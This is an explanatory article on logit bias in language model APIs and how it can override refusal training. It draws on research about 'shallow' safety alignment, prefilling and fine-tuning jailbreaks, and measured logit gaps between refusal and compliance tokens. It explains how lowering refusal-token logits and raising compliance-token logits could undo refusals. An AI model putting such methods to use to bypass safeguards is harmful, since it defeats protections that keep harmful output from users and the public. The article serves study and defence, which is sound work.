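# How logit bias settings can undo a language model's refusals and output restrictions

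## What is logit bias, and what restricts a language model's output?

Logit bias is a setting in some language model services and software libraries that makes chosen words more or less likely to appear in the model's output. A developer chooses from the fragments that the model builds words from and assigns a number to each choice. A positive number makes a fragment more likely, and a negative number makes it less likely. This changes neither the model nor the request. Most uses are minor, such as keeping an overused phrase out of a summary. The setting matters for safety because a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests also depends on which words are likely, so changing those likelihoods can weaken that tendency.

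### How a model writes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words, or symbols. OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage* puts the typical English token at about four characters, or three quarters of a word. It splits "ChatGPT is great!" into six tokens: "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!". The space before "is" is part of the token. Adding a space before a word or capitalizing it often makes it a different token with a different number, which causes much of the trouble people have with logit bias.

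OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens, according to *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, an article by Latitude, the company behind the text game AI Dungeon. "Paris" and " Paris", with a leading space, were separate tokens. The rarer lower-case " paris" had no token of its own, so the model had to produce it from two tokens, " par" and "is".

At each step, the model takes the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative and have no fixed sum, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one. Software then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer ends. Turning scores into text this way is called decoding.

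In an example from Latitude's article, GPT-3 was asked for the capital of France. It gave " Paris" a 41% probability of being the next token, "par" 13%, and " France", " The" and " fr" just under 2% each. The rest of the vocabulary shared the remaining 40% or so. Even for an easy question, the model produces a long list of possible tokens and their probabilities at each step, and the text a reader sees contains one token from each list.

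The software doesn't have to pick the most likely token. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the documentation of an open-source library for running models, describes the usual controls. Temperature sets how random the choice is. When it is close to zero, the software in effect always takes the most likely token. Top-k sampling keeps only a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities reach a set total. Microsoft (2023) illustrates top-p with the sentence "The cat climbed up the". If "tree", "roof" and "wall" together hold about 90% of the probability, a top-p of 90% keeps only those three. All of these controls treat tokens according to their rank or probability, whereas logit bias can target a specific token, such as "roof".

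### The setting itself

In OpenAI's version, logit bias is a map from token numbers to values between -100 and 100. *Create completion*, a page in OpenAI's reference for its API (the interface through which other software calls the model), specifies that the service adds each value to the token's logit before sampling. Values between -1 and 1 should make a token somewhat less or more likely, while values like -100 or 100 should ban it or make it the only token selected. A token's odds change exponentially with the value, because softmax exponentiates the logits.

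The standard example comes from an OpenAI help article. A model continuing "Once upon a" will very probably write " time". When both "time" and " time" have a bias of -100, the model instead writes "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", which is how Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" continues after the same three words. The model still writes coherent text under the ban, but it uses another familiar continuation.

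A bias list works as intended only with the vocabulary it was written for. In the forum thread *Feedback on OpenAI API Documentation*, a developer said that the article's token numbers, 2435 and 640, belong to GPT-3's vocabulary, and that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 number the same two tokens 1712 and 892. The article's sample code calls GPT-3.5. If the developer is right, anyone who copies the code bans two unrelated tokens and does not ban "time".

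Latitude's Paris example shows how the effect of a bias depends on its size. A bias of -1 on " Paris" cut the token's probability from 41% to about 20%, still just ahead of " par" at about 18%, and GPT-3 gave the same answer as before. With a bias of -10, the token dropped out and GPT-3 answered "paris" in lower case, using the tokens " par" and "is". The answer changed in substance, to "France is a country", only when Latitude also penalised " par". The biases left the model's knowledge of the capital intact but changed which spellings of it could appear, and when one was blocked, GPT-3 produced the next most likely continuation.

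### What developers use it for

The simplest use of logit bias is to ban a word. OpenAI's help article gives the example of a recipe generator for someone who owns no pot. If the token for "pot" is banned, the recipe may call for a saucepan instead. AI21's *Logit bias*, which documents the setting for its older Jurassic-2 models, shows the effect of banning "a box of", a single token that spans three words. After the prompt "Life is like", the completion changes from a box of chocolates to "riding a bicycle". Developers also use milder penalties to adjust style. One participant in the forum thread on OpenAI's documentation penalised words that GPT models overuse in summaries and headings, including "bolster" and "unveil". A few weeks later, the developer reported a clear drop in those words and no harm to the rest of the wording, though this was an impression and not a measurement.

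Favouring a word takes more care. For a site with microwave recipes, OpenAI settled by trial and error on a bias of 5 for "microwave". At 1 the word often failed to appear and at 10 it appeared too often, so the useful range was narrow.

A third use is to restrict answers to a fixed set of labels, so that a program can sort messages into categories without parsing free text. This works best when each label is a single token. In another forum thread, *Is there a way to assign a logit bias to words*, a developer with labels such as "Alarms_1" and "Restaurant_2" favoured the tokens for the digits and mostly got "Restaurant_1", which combines parts of two labels. The bias had raised each token's score at every position, regardless of the text before it. Hugging Face's library offers a stricter tool, a function that takes the text so far and returns the tokens allowed next.

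A fixed logit bias is the simplest kind of logit manipulation, the general term for changing tokens' logits or probabilities during decoding. OpenAI's frequency and presence penalties are another kind. According to OpenAI's guide, they discourage repetition by subtracting from the logits of tokens that have already appeared. Some watermarking methods also shift token probabilities, in a hidden pattern that a detector can later recover.

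AI Dungeon was an early large-scale use of logit bias by a company to control content. Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched the game in December 2019, and OpenAI later gave it early access to a more powerful commercial model, according to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*. Players typed what their character did, and the model wrote what happened next. Latitude let players ban words, and some chose "suddenly" because it tended to come just before their character's death. The software searched GPT-3's vocabulary for every single-token form of the word, found three, and gave each a bias of -100. For a word made of several tokens, it also lowered the odds of the first token, and Latitude admitted that this blocked some acceptable but rare words. The game's "safe mode" worked the same way, using lists of tokens that Latitude drew up.

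AI Dungeon replaced its word bans with written instructions to the model and changes to its separate safety systems. The company explains in *What happened to Banned Words?* that a player who banned "car" could still see "Car", which is a separate token, while "cartoon", "carry" and "scar" might become rarer because they share the fragment. Players who expected to ban a subject had banned only some of its spellings. Newer models had also stopped supporting logit bias, so the feature did nothing on them.

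### Three ways to restrict output

An output restriction is any limit on what a system may write. AI Dungeon has had more than one kind. They differ in where they act, and that determines whether a logit bias can affect them.

Developers train a model to decline harmful requests, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (a method that rewards answers people prefer). This training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its logits, so that after a harmful request, the tokens that open a refusal score high and the tokens that open a compliant answer score low. Refusal training adds no separate component that inspects the request and blocks the reply. The model writes a refusal one token at a time, as it writes everything else. A logit bias therefore acts directly on this restriction, because it changes the scores after the model has computed them and before the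 software picks a token. It acts just as directly on restrictions in a system prompt, the instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's text, because those also work only by shifting the model's probabilities.

Token bans are logit biases applied during decoding. In vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, the *logits_process* code bans a one-token word by adding minus infinity to its logit. For a longer word, it adds minus infinity only to the last token, and only when the preceding tokens already match, so that "par" stays available for "parade" when the banned word is "paris". Whether a second bias can undo a ban depends on how the developer built it. No finite number can offset minus infinity, but a large positive bias can cancel a ban made with -100 if the service lets the same person set both. Either kind of ban covers only the tokens on its list, so the same content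 can return in a different spelling, as happened with GPT-3's lower-case "paris".

A filter checks the text of a user's request or the main model's answer, using a list of keywords or a second model that classifies the text. It can check an answer once it is finished or as it streams out. Among the reasons a model stopped writing, OpenAI's API reference lists "content_filter" separately from the ordinary "stop" and "length", for cases where a filter flagged content and the service left it out. A logit bias cannot affect a filter directly, because the filter works on text rather than logits. The bias does not change the request that a filter checks, and a filter that checks the answer can still catch what the biased model writes.

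This independence has limits. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) recommends detection systems of this kind as one layer among several, but warns that attackers can defeat them too and that they may fail in the same cases as the model they monitor. A logit bias could also push an answer into wording that a weak filter misses. Still, if a system relies on refusal training alone, a logit bias can override its only restriction.

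### Jailbreaks, attackers and mistakes

A jailbreak is any method that gets a model to produce what its restrictions are meant to prevent. This definition is broader than the one in NIST's glossary, which defines a jailbreak as an attack through prompting. NIST counts logit bias as part of query access, the ability to send requests to a model and receive answers, and notes that some services give users more control over generation than others. An attacker who sets a bias therefore needs only a customer's access, but the attack is not in the wording of the prompt, so it fits the broader definition more clearly than NIST's.

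A jailbreak can change a model's prompt, its weights, or its decoding. Changing the prompt is the best-known approach. For example, an attacker might wrap a request in a role-play or disguise it with an encoding. In refusal suppression, a technique on NIST's list, the attacker tells the model not to refuse, hoping to make refusals less probable and compliance more probable. An attacker who can fine-tune a model, through a provider's service or on a downloaded copy, can change the weights to train the refusals away, which NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention. Changing the decoding leaves both the prompt and the weights alone. The attacker targets the same probabilities as in refusal suppression, but sets them by arithmetic instead of relying on the model to follow an instruction. Anyone who inspects only the conversation, or only the model file, will find nothing unusual. With an open-weight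 model, whose parameters anyone can download, whoever runs the model controls the decoding completely.

NIST reserves the term misuse enablement for attacks in which someone deliberately circumvents the restrictions that a system's owner has imposed. A developer who biases tokens to improve an app's style has no such aim, but the software changes the logits in the same way whatever the reason. Some words that sound stiff in a chatbot also appear at the start of refusals. The developer who trimmed "bolster" and "unveil" from summaries chose words that no refusal depends on. Another developer, who wants a chatbot to apologise less, could suppress words that refusals do depend on and never find out, because tests of the chatbot's tone are unlikely to include harmful requests.

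## How does a bias change what the model writes?

The softmax function gives the exact effect of a logit bias at any single step, but the effect on a whole answer is harder to predict because each token changes the scores for the tokens after it.

### From logits to odds

Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each token's logit, then divides each result by the sum of all of them. If z(i) is the logit of token i, its probability p(i) is

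p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

where the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. Now suppose a developer puts a bias b on one token, k. Since exp(z(k) + b) equals e^b × exp(z(k)), the probability of that token becomes

p′(k) = e^b × exp(z(k)) / (e^b × exp(z(k)) + S)

where S is the sum of the exponentials for all the other tokens, which the bias leaves alone.

A bias of b multiplies a token's odds by e^b, whatever the other logits are. A token's odds are the probability that the software picks it divided by the probability that it picks something else. Without the bias, the odds of token k are exp(z(k)) / S. With the bias, they are e^b × exp(z(k)) / S.

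Latitude's Paris test fits this rule. A probability of 41% means odds of about 0.69 to 1. A bias of -1 multiplies the odds by 0.37, which gives 0.26 to 1, or a probability of about 20%, as Latitude measured.

### A worked example

Suppose that after "Once upon a" a model gives " time" a probability of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. A bias of -5 on " time" multiplies the odds by e^-5, about 0.0067, reducing them to 0.67 to 1. The probability is then 0.67 / 1.67, or about 0.40. A bias of -10 multiplies the original odds by about 0.000045, and the probability falls to about 0.0045.

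The lost probability goes to the other tokens, in proportion to what they already had. Their exponentials have not changed, so their probabilities all grow by the same factor. A bias of -5 raises their combined probability from 0.01 to 0.60, making each one 60 times as likely. If " midnight" started at 0.004 and " star" at 0.002, they rise to 0.24 and 0.12. With a bias of -10, the factor is just under 100, and they reach about 0.40 and 0.20.

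The replacement therefore comes from the model's own ranking and may be close in meaning to the token the developer wanted to avoid.

### Why the starting probability matters

The same bias can transform one choice and barely affect another. The table applies the odds rule to four starting probabilities.

| Probability without bias | With a bias of -1 | With a bias of -5 | With a bias of -10 |
|---|---|---|---|
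| 99.99% | 99.97% | 98.5% | 31% |
| 99% | 97.3% | 40% | 0.45% |
| 50% | 26.9% | 0.67% | 0.0045% |
| 1% | 0.37% | 0.0068% | 0.00005% |

A bias of -5 nearly eliminates a token that had a 50% chance, but a token at 99.99% still appears more than 98% of the time. Lowering a token's chance to 50% takes a bias equal to the negative of the natural logarithm of its odds, which is about -4.6 for a token at 99% and -9.2 for one at 99.99%. This dependence on the starting probability is a good reason for the warning in OpenAI's *Completions* reference that the exact effect of a value varies from model to model.

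A bias of -100 bans a token in practice, almost regardless of its original probability. It multiplies the token's odds by e^-100, or about 4 × 10^-44, so even a token that began at 99.99% ends up with a probability of around 4 × 10^-40. The probability is not strictly zero, and OpenAI describes the value as blocking a token "in most cases". The exceptions arise because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every token's logit changes nothing. If a developer gives -100 to every plausible token, those tokens keep their odds against one another and become less likely only relative to tokens without the penalty. Likewise, two tokens that both receive +100 push out almost everything else but keep their original ratio.

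### Temperature and top-p

Temperature, written T, divides every logit before softmax. If the software adds the bias first, the biased token's score becomes (z(k) + b) / T, and its odds are e^(b/T) times what they would be at the same temperature without the bias. At a temperature of 0.5, a bias of -5 then acts like -10, and at a temperature of 2 it acts like -2.5. Even at 2, the highest temperature OpenAI's API accepts, a bias of -100 added before the division would act like -50 and cut the token's odds by a factor of about 5 × 10^21. If the software added the bias after the division, the odds would be multiplied by e^b at every temperature.

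At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest logit, a method called greedy sampling. Some adjustments can never change which token that is, and software can skip them in this mode, according to vLLM's *logits processors* documentation. A logit bias can change it, but only if the bias is large enough to put a different token first. In the example, a bias of -5 leaves " time" at 0.40 and " midnight" at 0.24, so greedy sampling still always picks " time". At -6, " midnight" moves ahead and is always picked. A developer who tests the bias of -5 at temperature zero will see no effect, while users at a temperature of 1 will get something other than " time" in 60% of answers.

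Top-p sampling creates a different threshold. With top-p at 95% and no bias, " time" alone exceeds the limit, so the software discards every other token. A bias of -1 lowers " time" to 97.3%, which is still above the limit, so the output doesn't change. Once the bias passes about -1.7, " time" drops below 95% and the software keeps other tokens too. At -5, these include " midnight", " star" and a tail of rarer words that top-p would have removed without the bias. The bias has therefore removed much of top-p's protection against odd continuations.

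All this assumes that the program applies the bias before top-p. If it applied top-p first, only " time" would remain, and no finite bias could reduce its probability, because softmax gives a sole remaining token 100%. The order can therefore decide whether a setting has a large effect or none, and it differs between programs. vLLM adds the bias first, then applies repetition penalties, temperature and finally top-k and top-p. In llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary computers, the default order puts top-p ahead of temperature, according to Debian's *llama-server* manual, which lists logit bias as a separate option outside that sequence. Mistral AI's *Concept Deep Dive* on sampling notes more generally that the order of the steps affects the final distribution. A bias value that works well in one program therefore needs to be tested again in another.

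### How one token changes the rest

The calculation so far covers only one token. The model computes new logits after every token, so the probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before it.

In OpenAI's Poe example, banning "time" made " midnight" more likely at the first step. The ban had very little effect on " dreary", " while" or " pondered", which were likely because " midnight" was now in the text. Under the milder bias of -5, the first factor in the product, the probability of " midnight", rises from 0.004 to 0.24. The later factors hardly change, because " time" was already unlikely at those points. The whole line becomes about 60 times as likely, although the bias applied to none of its words.

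A small intervention can therefore redirect a long text if it comes where the possible continuations diverge. After "Once upon a", the next token determines whether the model writes a fairy tale or a poem. Later in the poem, a bias on a single token would more likely cause a misquotation than change the subject.

### The same form as preference training

A logit bias has a close mathematical relationship to reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the main methods for teaching models to refuse. Besides rewarding the answers that people prefer, developers penalise the model for drifting too far from the version they started with, the reference model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*,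 write the aim as maximising the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets how strongly to discourage drift. The best possible solution is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a complete answer, r is the reward and π_ref is the reference model. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. The softmax formula with a bias b(i) on each token can take the same shape:

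p′(i) = p(i) × exp(b(i)) / Z

Both formulas multiply the old probability by the exponential of a score and then rescale the result to get the new probability. The score is the bias in one formula and the reward divided by β in the other.

The first formula deals with whole answers. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) work out a second, which gives the ideal solution one token at a time. At each step, the ideal logits equal the reference model's logits plus a correction for every token. The correction for a given token is the logarithm of the average of exp(r / β) over all the ways the reference model might finish the answer after writing that token. Tokens that tend to lead to better-rewarded answers get larger corrections. If the reward favours refusing a harmful request, the tokens that open a refusal become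 more likely at the first step.

For one prompt and one position, this correction is a list of numbers, one for each token. It is a logit bias, and subtracting it would restore the reference model's probabilities at that step. Suppose training has raised the probability of a refusal's opening token from 20% to 99%. Its odds have risen from 0.25 to 99, a factor of 396, and the natural logarithm of 396 is about 6, so a bias of -6 would return the token to roughly 20%. This would not restore the balance among the other tokens, which training has also changed. A complete reversal would need a value for every token in the vocabulary.

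Real training only approximates the ideal solution, and developers combine it with other methods, such as training on model answers written by people. But however a model was trained, the offset between its current and earlier logits at a given step is a list of numbers that someone could in principle subtract. The KL result shows that the ideal correction depends on the prompt and the text so far, so a fixed bias can't match it in every context.

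### Why the offset is only local

A fixed bias adds the same numbers at every step of every answer, while the correction from training changes from step to step. That correction may make an apology much more likely after a request for help with a crime, but have little effect on the same words in a letter to a disappointed customer. A bias that exactly cancels the correction in the first case makes apologies too rare in the second.

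Cohen and colleagues prove that a fixed bias reproduces the ideal solution everywhere if the correction has the same pattern for every prompt and every preceding text, apart from a constant added to all tokens. Likewise, one fixed bias can undo the training completely only if training changed every step in the same way. For cases that nearly meet this condition, they derive a guaranteed minimum improvement in the average reward. It equals a gain from the ideal solution minus a penalty of R × ε × √(T/8), where R is the range of the reward, ε is the largest mismatch at any step and T is here the number of tokens in the answer. For a reward of 0 or 1 and an answer of 2,048 tokens, the penalty is 16ε and the gain is at most 0.25, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if ε is below about 0.016. This is a worst-case bound, and a fixed bias may do better.

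In one set of experiments, researchers learned a bias value for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, using only sampled answers, correctness scores and token probabilities. Accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance, since it was measured on 5,000 problems. A larger rise on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, is inconclusive because it was measured on only 45 questions and has a margin of error of 13 percentage points either way.

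A second test, which rewarded short answers, showed the limits of a learned bias more clearly. The bias cut Llama's average answer from 941 tokens to 864, while ordinary fine-tuning cut it to 466. For Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba, the bias made practically no difference, while fine-tuning cut the average from 1,018 tokens to 276. The bias had mainly raised tokens that end or format an answer and lowered tokens that continue an explanation. It could not distinguish padding from a necessary step in a proof, and when the researchers pushed harder for brevity, answers stopped too early and accuracy fell. These tests concern mathematics, so they bear on refusals only indirectly, but in both cases a fixed list of numbers cannot respond to context.

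A negative bias can suppress harmless uses of a token more than the use a developer wants to block. It has the most effect where the token is one of several reasonable options. With a bias of -5, " time" still follows "Once upon a" in 40% of cases, because the model was almost certain of it before the bias. Later in the story, " time" might have a 30% chance after "for the first", which the same bias cuts to 0.3%.

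A positive bias can make the model use a word too often. Suppose that "microwave" has a probability of 1 in 100,000 at a typical point in a recipe. A bias of 1 raises this to about 3 in 100,000, so the word would still almost never appear in a recipe of a few hundred tokens. A bias of 5 raises it to about 1 in 670, or roughly one extra mention in every two recipes of 300 tokens. A bias of 10 raises it to 18%, and the word would appear at every fifth or sixth position, whether or not it made sense there. Real probabilities vary from one position to the next, but the effect of a bias grows exponentially, which explains why OpenAI found 1 too weak and 10 too strong.

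The bias also applies to specific tokens rather than to their meaning, so a ban on "pot" still allows "saucepan". A bias against the opening words of a refusal has the same limit, since the model can still refuse with different wording.

For these reasons, a fixed bias cannot reverse a model's training as a whole. It can still have a large effect at the step that determines the direction of the answer. *Strategic Deflection* (Rachidy, Hmamouche et al., 2025), drawing on earlier research, reports that safety training often changes mainly the first few tokens of an answer, where a change of direction can affect the most text.

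## Why can a change to a few tokens remove a refusal?

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for safety training that mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If a model declines harmful requests mostly because its answers tend to open with a refusal, then making another opening more likely, as a logit bias can, can bring back much of the behaviour that training suppressed. The researchers wrote the new openings directly into the answers instead of using a logit bias, so their results show how much depends on the opening but not how reliably a bias can change it.

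### The evidence for shallow alignment

Qi and colleagues gave chat models 330 harmful instructions. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with one of two stock refusals, an apology or a statement that it could not comply. A version of Google's Gemma 7B began 96.7% of its answers with a single stock phrase.

To measure the effect of such a phrase by itself, the researchers used base models, which have had no chat or safety training. They used prefilling, which means supplying the first words of an answer and letting the model continue. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful, with and without a refusal as the supplied opening. The ranges cover five openings.

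| Model | No opening supplied | Refusal opening supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 68.6% | 2.1% to 16.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, safety-trained | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B, base | 85.4% | 1.0% to 14.1% |
| Gemma-7B, safety-trained | 2.1% | 0% |

The base models had not been trained to refuse, but they usually continued a refusal when given its opening words. This is unsurprising, because base models learn from ordinary writing, where text that begins by declining a request seldom goes on to fulfil it. Training can therefore make a model look safe by raising the probability of a few opening words and changing little else.

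To see whether real training takes this shortcut, the researchers compared each safety-trained model with its base version, token by token, on harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. The KL divergence between the two was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Well into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicted the next token much as the base model did. When the researchers prefilled the safety-trained models' replies with longer and longer openings from these answers, the attack success rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

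Fine-tuning produced a similar result. Six small updates on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and changed the probabilities of the first few tokens the most. Unlike a logit bias, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, but the result suggests that much of the safety behaviour depends on the same few token positions.

### Why training tends to produce it

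Part of the explanation is that training rarely covers how a model should continue after a harmful opening. People who write example answers don't write refusals that start halfway through a set of harmful instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback scores answers that the model writes itself, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues point out that the model therefore receives almost no penalty for what it would have written after such an opening.

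*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) analyzes a training objective that keeps the usual KL penalty for drifting from the base model but replaces the reward with a penalty for expected harm. Let h(t) be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first t tokens. Young proves that the pressure to reduce harm at position t equals the covariance between h(t) and the gradient of the chosen token's log-probability. Training therefore adjusts a token's probability to reduce harm only if the choice of token changes how harmful the answer is likely to be. Once the opening has determined the expected harm, h(t) is the same whichever token comes next, so the covariance is zero and the KL term holds the later tokens close to the base model.

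On this account, shallow alignment is the best solution to the usual training objective, so training longer on that objective won't deepen it. The result is exact only when the early tokens fully determine whether the answer is harmful, which they don't always do in practice. Otherwise, Young shows that the training pressure on a later token is at most proportional to the square root of the uncertainty about harm that the token resolves. This pressure fades over the course of the answer and need not stop at any particular word.

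Training on written refusals also tends to act mostly on their first few tokens. It pushes up each correct token's logit in proportion to one minus the probability the model already gives that token, so a token at 5% gets 19 times the push of a token at 95%. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports these probabilities for two base Llama models on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of answer, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and stayed high, so most of what the model still had to learn about refusing was how to begin. The paper's formal proof assumes probabilities close to 1, but the researchers count values around 0.5 as high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would do. The measurements therefore support the tendency but don't meet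 the proof's conditions.

The preference datasets that developers use for this training may add to the effect. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, reports that what distinguishes the better answer from the worse one in these datasets often appears in the early tokens.

### The gap between refusing and complying

The KL divergence shows where training changed a model, but its units are hard to compare with a bias setting. Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, measure in logits instead. At the first position of the answer, they take the highest logit among tokens that open refusals and subtract the highest logit among tokens that open compliant answers. A positive gap favours refusing. They measure this gap on 520 harmful prompts, before and after training, in three small open-weight models.

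| Model | Median gap before training | Median gap after training | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | -3.8 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8 | 12.7 | 11.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 14.8 | 11.6 |

Training widened the gap on 97.5% to 99.8% of the prompts, depending on the model. A gap of g logits makes one token e^g times as likely as the other. In the trained models, the top refusal token was typically about 4.5 times as likely as the top compliant one for Qwen, about 330,000 times for Llama, and about 2.7 million times for Gemma.

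Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so even ratios this large correspond to small differences in logits. OpenAI's setting can move a token's logit by up to 100 in either direction, which is more than eight times the largest of the three mean shifts. This is enough to cancel everything training added to one token's logit at the first step. A tighter cap helps less than it may seem to, because a user can lower the logits of refusing tokens and raise those of complying tokens, and the two changes add up.

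These figures come from three models with between half a billion and two billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial chatbots. The shift was more than twice as large in two of them as in the third. The gap compares only the top refusal token with the top compliance token. Lowering the top refusal token's score leaves the other refusal tokens unchanged, and the next highest then determines the gap. The base versions of Llama and Gemma already slightly favoured refusal words at this position, so exactly reversing the shift from training would not by itself make compliance the likelier opening on a typical prompt.

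### A shift that ignores the request

Part of the increase in refusal tokens' scores does not depend on the request. Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, noticed that models with strong safety training sometimes refused harmless questions, and that these refusals often began with the same few words. They suspected that training had made those words more likely in all contexts.

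To check, they built 500 inputs out of random tokens and ran them through a model of about 7 billion parameters before and after safety training. They recorded the average change in every token's logit at each of the first 20 positions of the answer. The logits of negative words of the kind that open refusals had risen well above the rest, even though a random string asks for nothing and safety training would ideally leave the response to it unchanged. Stronger safety training produced a larger rise, and deleting nearly 2,000 training answers that began with such words did not eliminate it.

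The researchers then subtracted the average change from the logits while the model was writing. The model refused fewer harmless requests, and its safety scores held up. In one configuration, its win rate against an earlier version in helpfulness comparisons judged by GPT-4 rose from 59% to 67%. Some answers lost their negative opening but were still unhelpful.

The safety training still worked because the subtraction removed only the part of the shift common to all requests. Suppose training raises a refusal token's logit by 8 after a harmful request and by 2 after random text. Subtracting 2 removes the excess on harmless questions and leaves an increase of 6 in response to harmful ones, while subtracting 8 removes both. Tran and colleagues estimated the common part separately for each token at each position. They warn that the method would break the safety training if the inputs used for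 the estimate overlapped heavily with the topics of the safety data, because the average would then include the response to harmful requests.

A developer whose chatbot keeps refusing ordinary questions is therefore dealing with a real defect, and correcting the logits is a reasonable fix. But measuring the excess requires the model's logits from before and after safety training. Customers of a commercial API can normally access only the finished model, so they have to guess the size of the correction.

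### When a refusal survives

Refusals are not always as easy to remove as the shallow alignment argument suggests. If the opening tokens of a refusal are blocked after a harmful request, the model may begin another refusal with different ones. In Li and Liu's test, the model's most likely first token was on a predefined list of refusal tokens for 92.1% to 98.8% of prompts. Most of the other responses began with a longer preamble and refused a few words later.

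A model can also start to comply and then stop, but recent tests suggest that it seldom does so once the harmful content is under way. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) prefilled models with passages from harmful answers. In models without extra protection, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, 25 tokens cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing for longer, but after 100 tokens it refused less than a quarter of the time. The true refusal rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers searched only the next 50 tokens for stock phrases and counted a model that declined later or in unusual words as complying.

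Prefilling is also a harsher test than a logit bias, because the model has to continue from text that already complies with the request. A biased model writes its own opening, which may be neutral enough to lead to either compliance or refusal. But the bias persists throughout the response, so a later refusal in the same words is also less likely.

Lyu and colleagues doubt that depth is the right way to describe the problem. When they inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal, the model could switch to a harmful answer even after declining at length. They think the underlying weakness is that language models tend to continue whatever they have just written, and that the first few tokens matter because they usually set the direction. This tendency can also help safety. The base models in the 2024 experiments continued refusals that they would not have started, so a refusal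 that gets past a bias by opening with different words has a good chance of continuing to the end.

A model may still represent a request as harmful internally even when it no longer refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds separate signals for harmfulness and refusal in a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to its logits. The harmfulness signal appears mainly at the end of the user's instruction, and the refusal signal appears mainly at the tokens between the instruction and the answer. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal without fully reversing the harmfulness signal.

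A logit bias fits this pattern even more strictly. Because it acts on finished scores, it can affect the hidden states only at later steps, through the tokens it has caused the software to pick. Zhang and colleagues show that a signal of harm can persist in those later states too. They inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of an answer and trained a simple classifier on the hidden states at that point. The classifier distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy across several families of open-weight models. The same method worked much less well on the hidden states of the last token the model had written. Developers can use this signal to build a defence, but on its own it did not stop the models from continuing.

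### Newer models and reasoning models

Work from 2025 and 2026 still finds shallow alignment in ordinary chat models. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes the safeguards of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct as concentrated in the first few output tokens. The pattern also appears in diffusion language models, which fill in an answer's tokens over a series of steps, not necessarily from left to right. *A2D* (2025) measured how far two versions of one such model, LLaDA, diverged from the base model. The divergence was high in the earliest steps and quickly shrank, whatever order the software filled the positions in.

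Other training methods affect more of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with Staged-Competence, which trains in stages. Over the first 128 tokens of 200 unsafe answers, the staged method suppressed the unsafe tokens about three times as much in total, and more strongly at virtually every position. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that models trained to reason about safety diverge strongly from the base model throughout their answers to safety prompts, but only slightly on general prompts. Shallowness is therefore a common result of standard training, and developers can reduce it.

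There is less evidence for closed commercial models, because comparing a trained model with its base version requires token probabilities from both, and companies rarely offer the base version. The Claude Sonnet 4 result is indirect, and Anthropic has released several newer models since.

Reasoning models complicate the account because the decision to refuse can form in the chain of thought they write before the answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open-weight reasoning models on 1,946 prompts, generating five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain. Answers agreed with one another much more when they shared a chain than when they shared only the prompt, so the reasoning influenced whether the model refused.

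The researchers then looked at 32 prompts for which the chain of thought determined whether the model complied. In a small Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often decided the outcome. For one prompt, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the same shallow pattern, but at the start of the reasoning instead of the start of the answer. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, whose safety training teaches it to reason about written policies, the outcome was decided more gradually. Because the researchers chose prompts on which the outcome varied, this difference between the models may not hold for requests that a model refuses every time.

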